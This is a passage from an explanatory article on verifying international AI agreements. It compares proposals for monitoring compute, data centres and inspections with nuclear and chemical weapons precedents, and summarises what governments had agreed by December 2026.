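Much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. MIRI's low threshold makes close monitoring necessary, but a government that considers the threshold far too low will see little reason to accept such monitoring.

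The two teams from the Uppsala workshop also reached different conclusions. Wan and colleagues expect AI oversight to remain selective and less intrusive, with required reporting and inspections after particular events. They think deep access to models and training data would be much harder to introduce and justify, though they say strong political pressure could change this. Their forecast is plausible, but reports that nobody can check would have the same weakness as Iraq's declarations before 1991.

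Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Reluctance to make such accusations is the main reason states have never demanded a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. The system would work only if legitimate sites seldom triggered inspections, because governments would soon object to inspections prompted by harmless changes, such as new working hours at a paper mill.

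In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Akash Wasil of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, doubts that the IAEA is a sufficient model. Wasil notes that the bombing of Japan had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before governments founded the agency, whereas experts still disagree about the danger of AI. Enforcement also depends on the most powerful countries. When Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, the convention's inspectorate suspended some of Syria's privileges, but the Security Council blocked stronger measures. With AI, the two countries that most need inspecting would be the United States and China, which both have a veto on the council.

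Wasil still thinks agreements are worth pursuing because they could buy time for safety research, a more modest aim than MIRI's, which allows for a halt of several decades. Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, think it may be too early for formal limits. They suggest governments could start with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other about military AI research.

Security may be as hard to negotiate as enforcement, because a register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. But those two countries could retaliate if attacked, and Iran's experience since 2025 gives weaker countries reason to worry about what happens to inspected sites.

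### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026, some AI companies had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, and leading American companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The European Union had legal powers to evaluate models, and the United States and China were holding talks on AI. None of these weaker arrangements gave the United States or China the right to inspect the other's data centres. The Korea Times reported that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said they had agreed that having guardrails for AI was good. Inspectors would need a much more specific rule to verify compliance.
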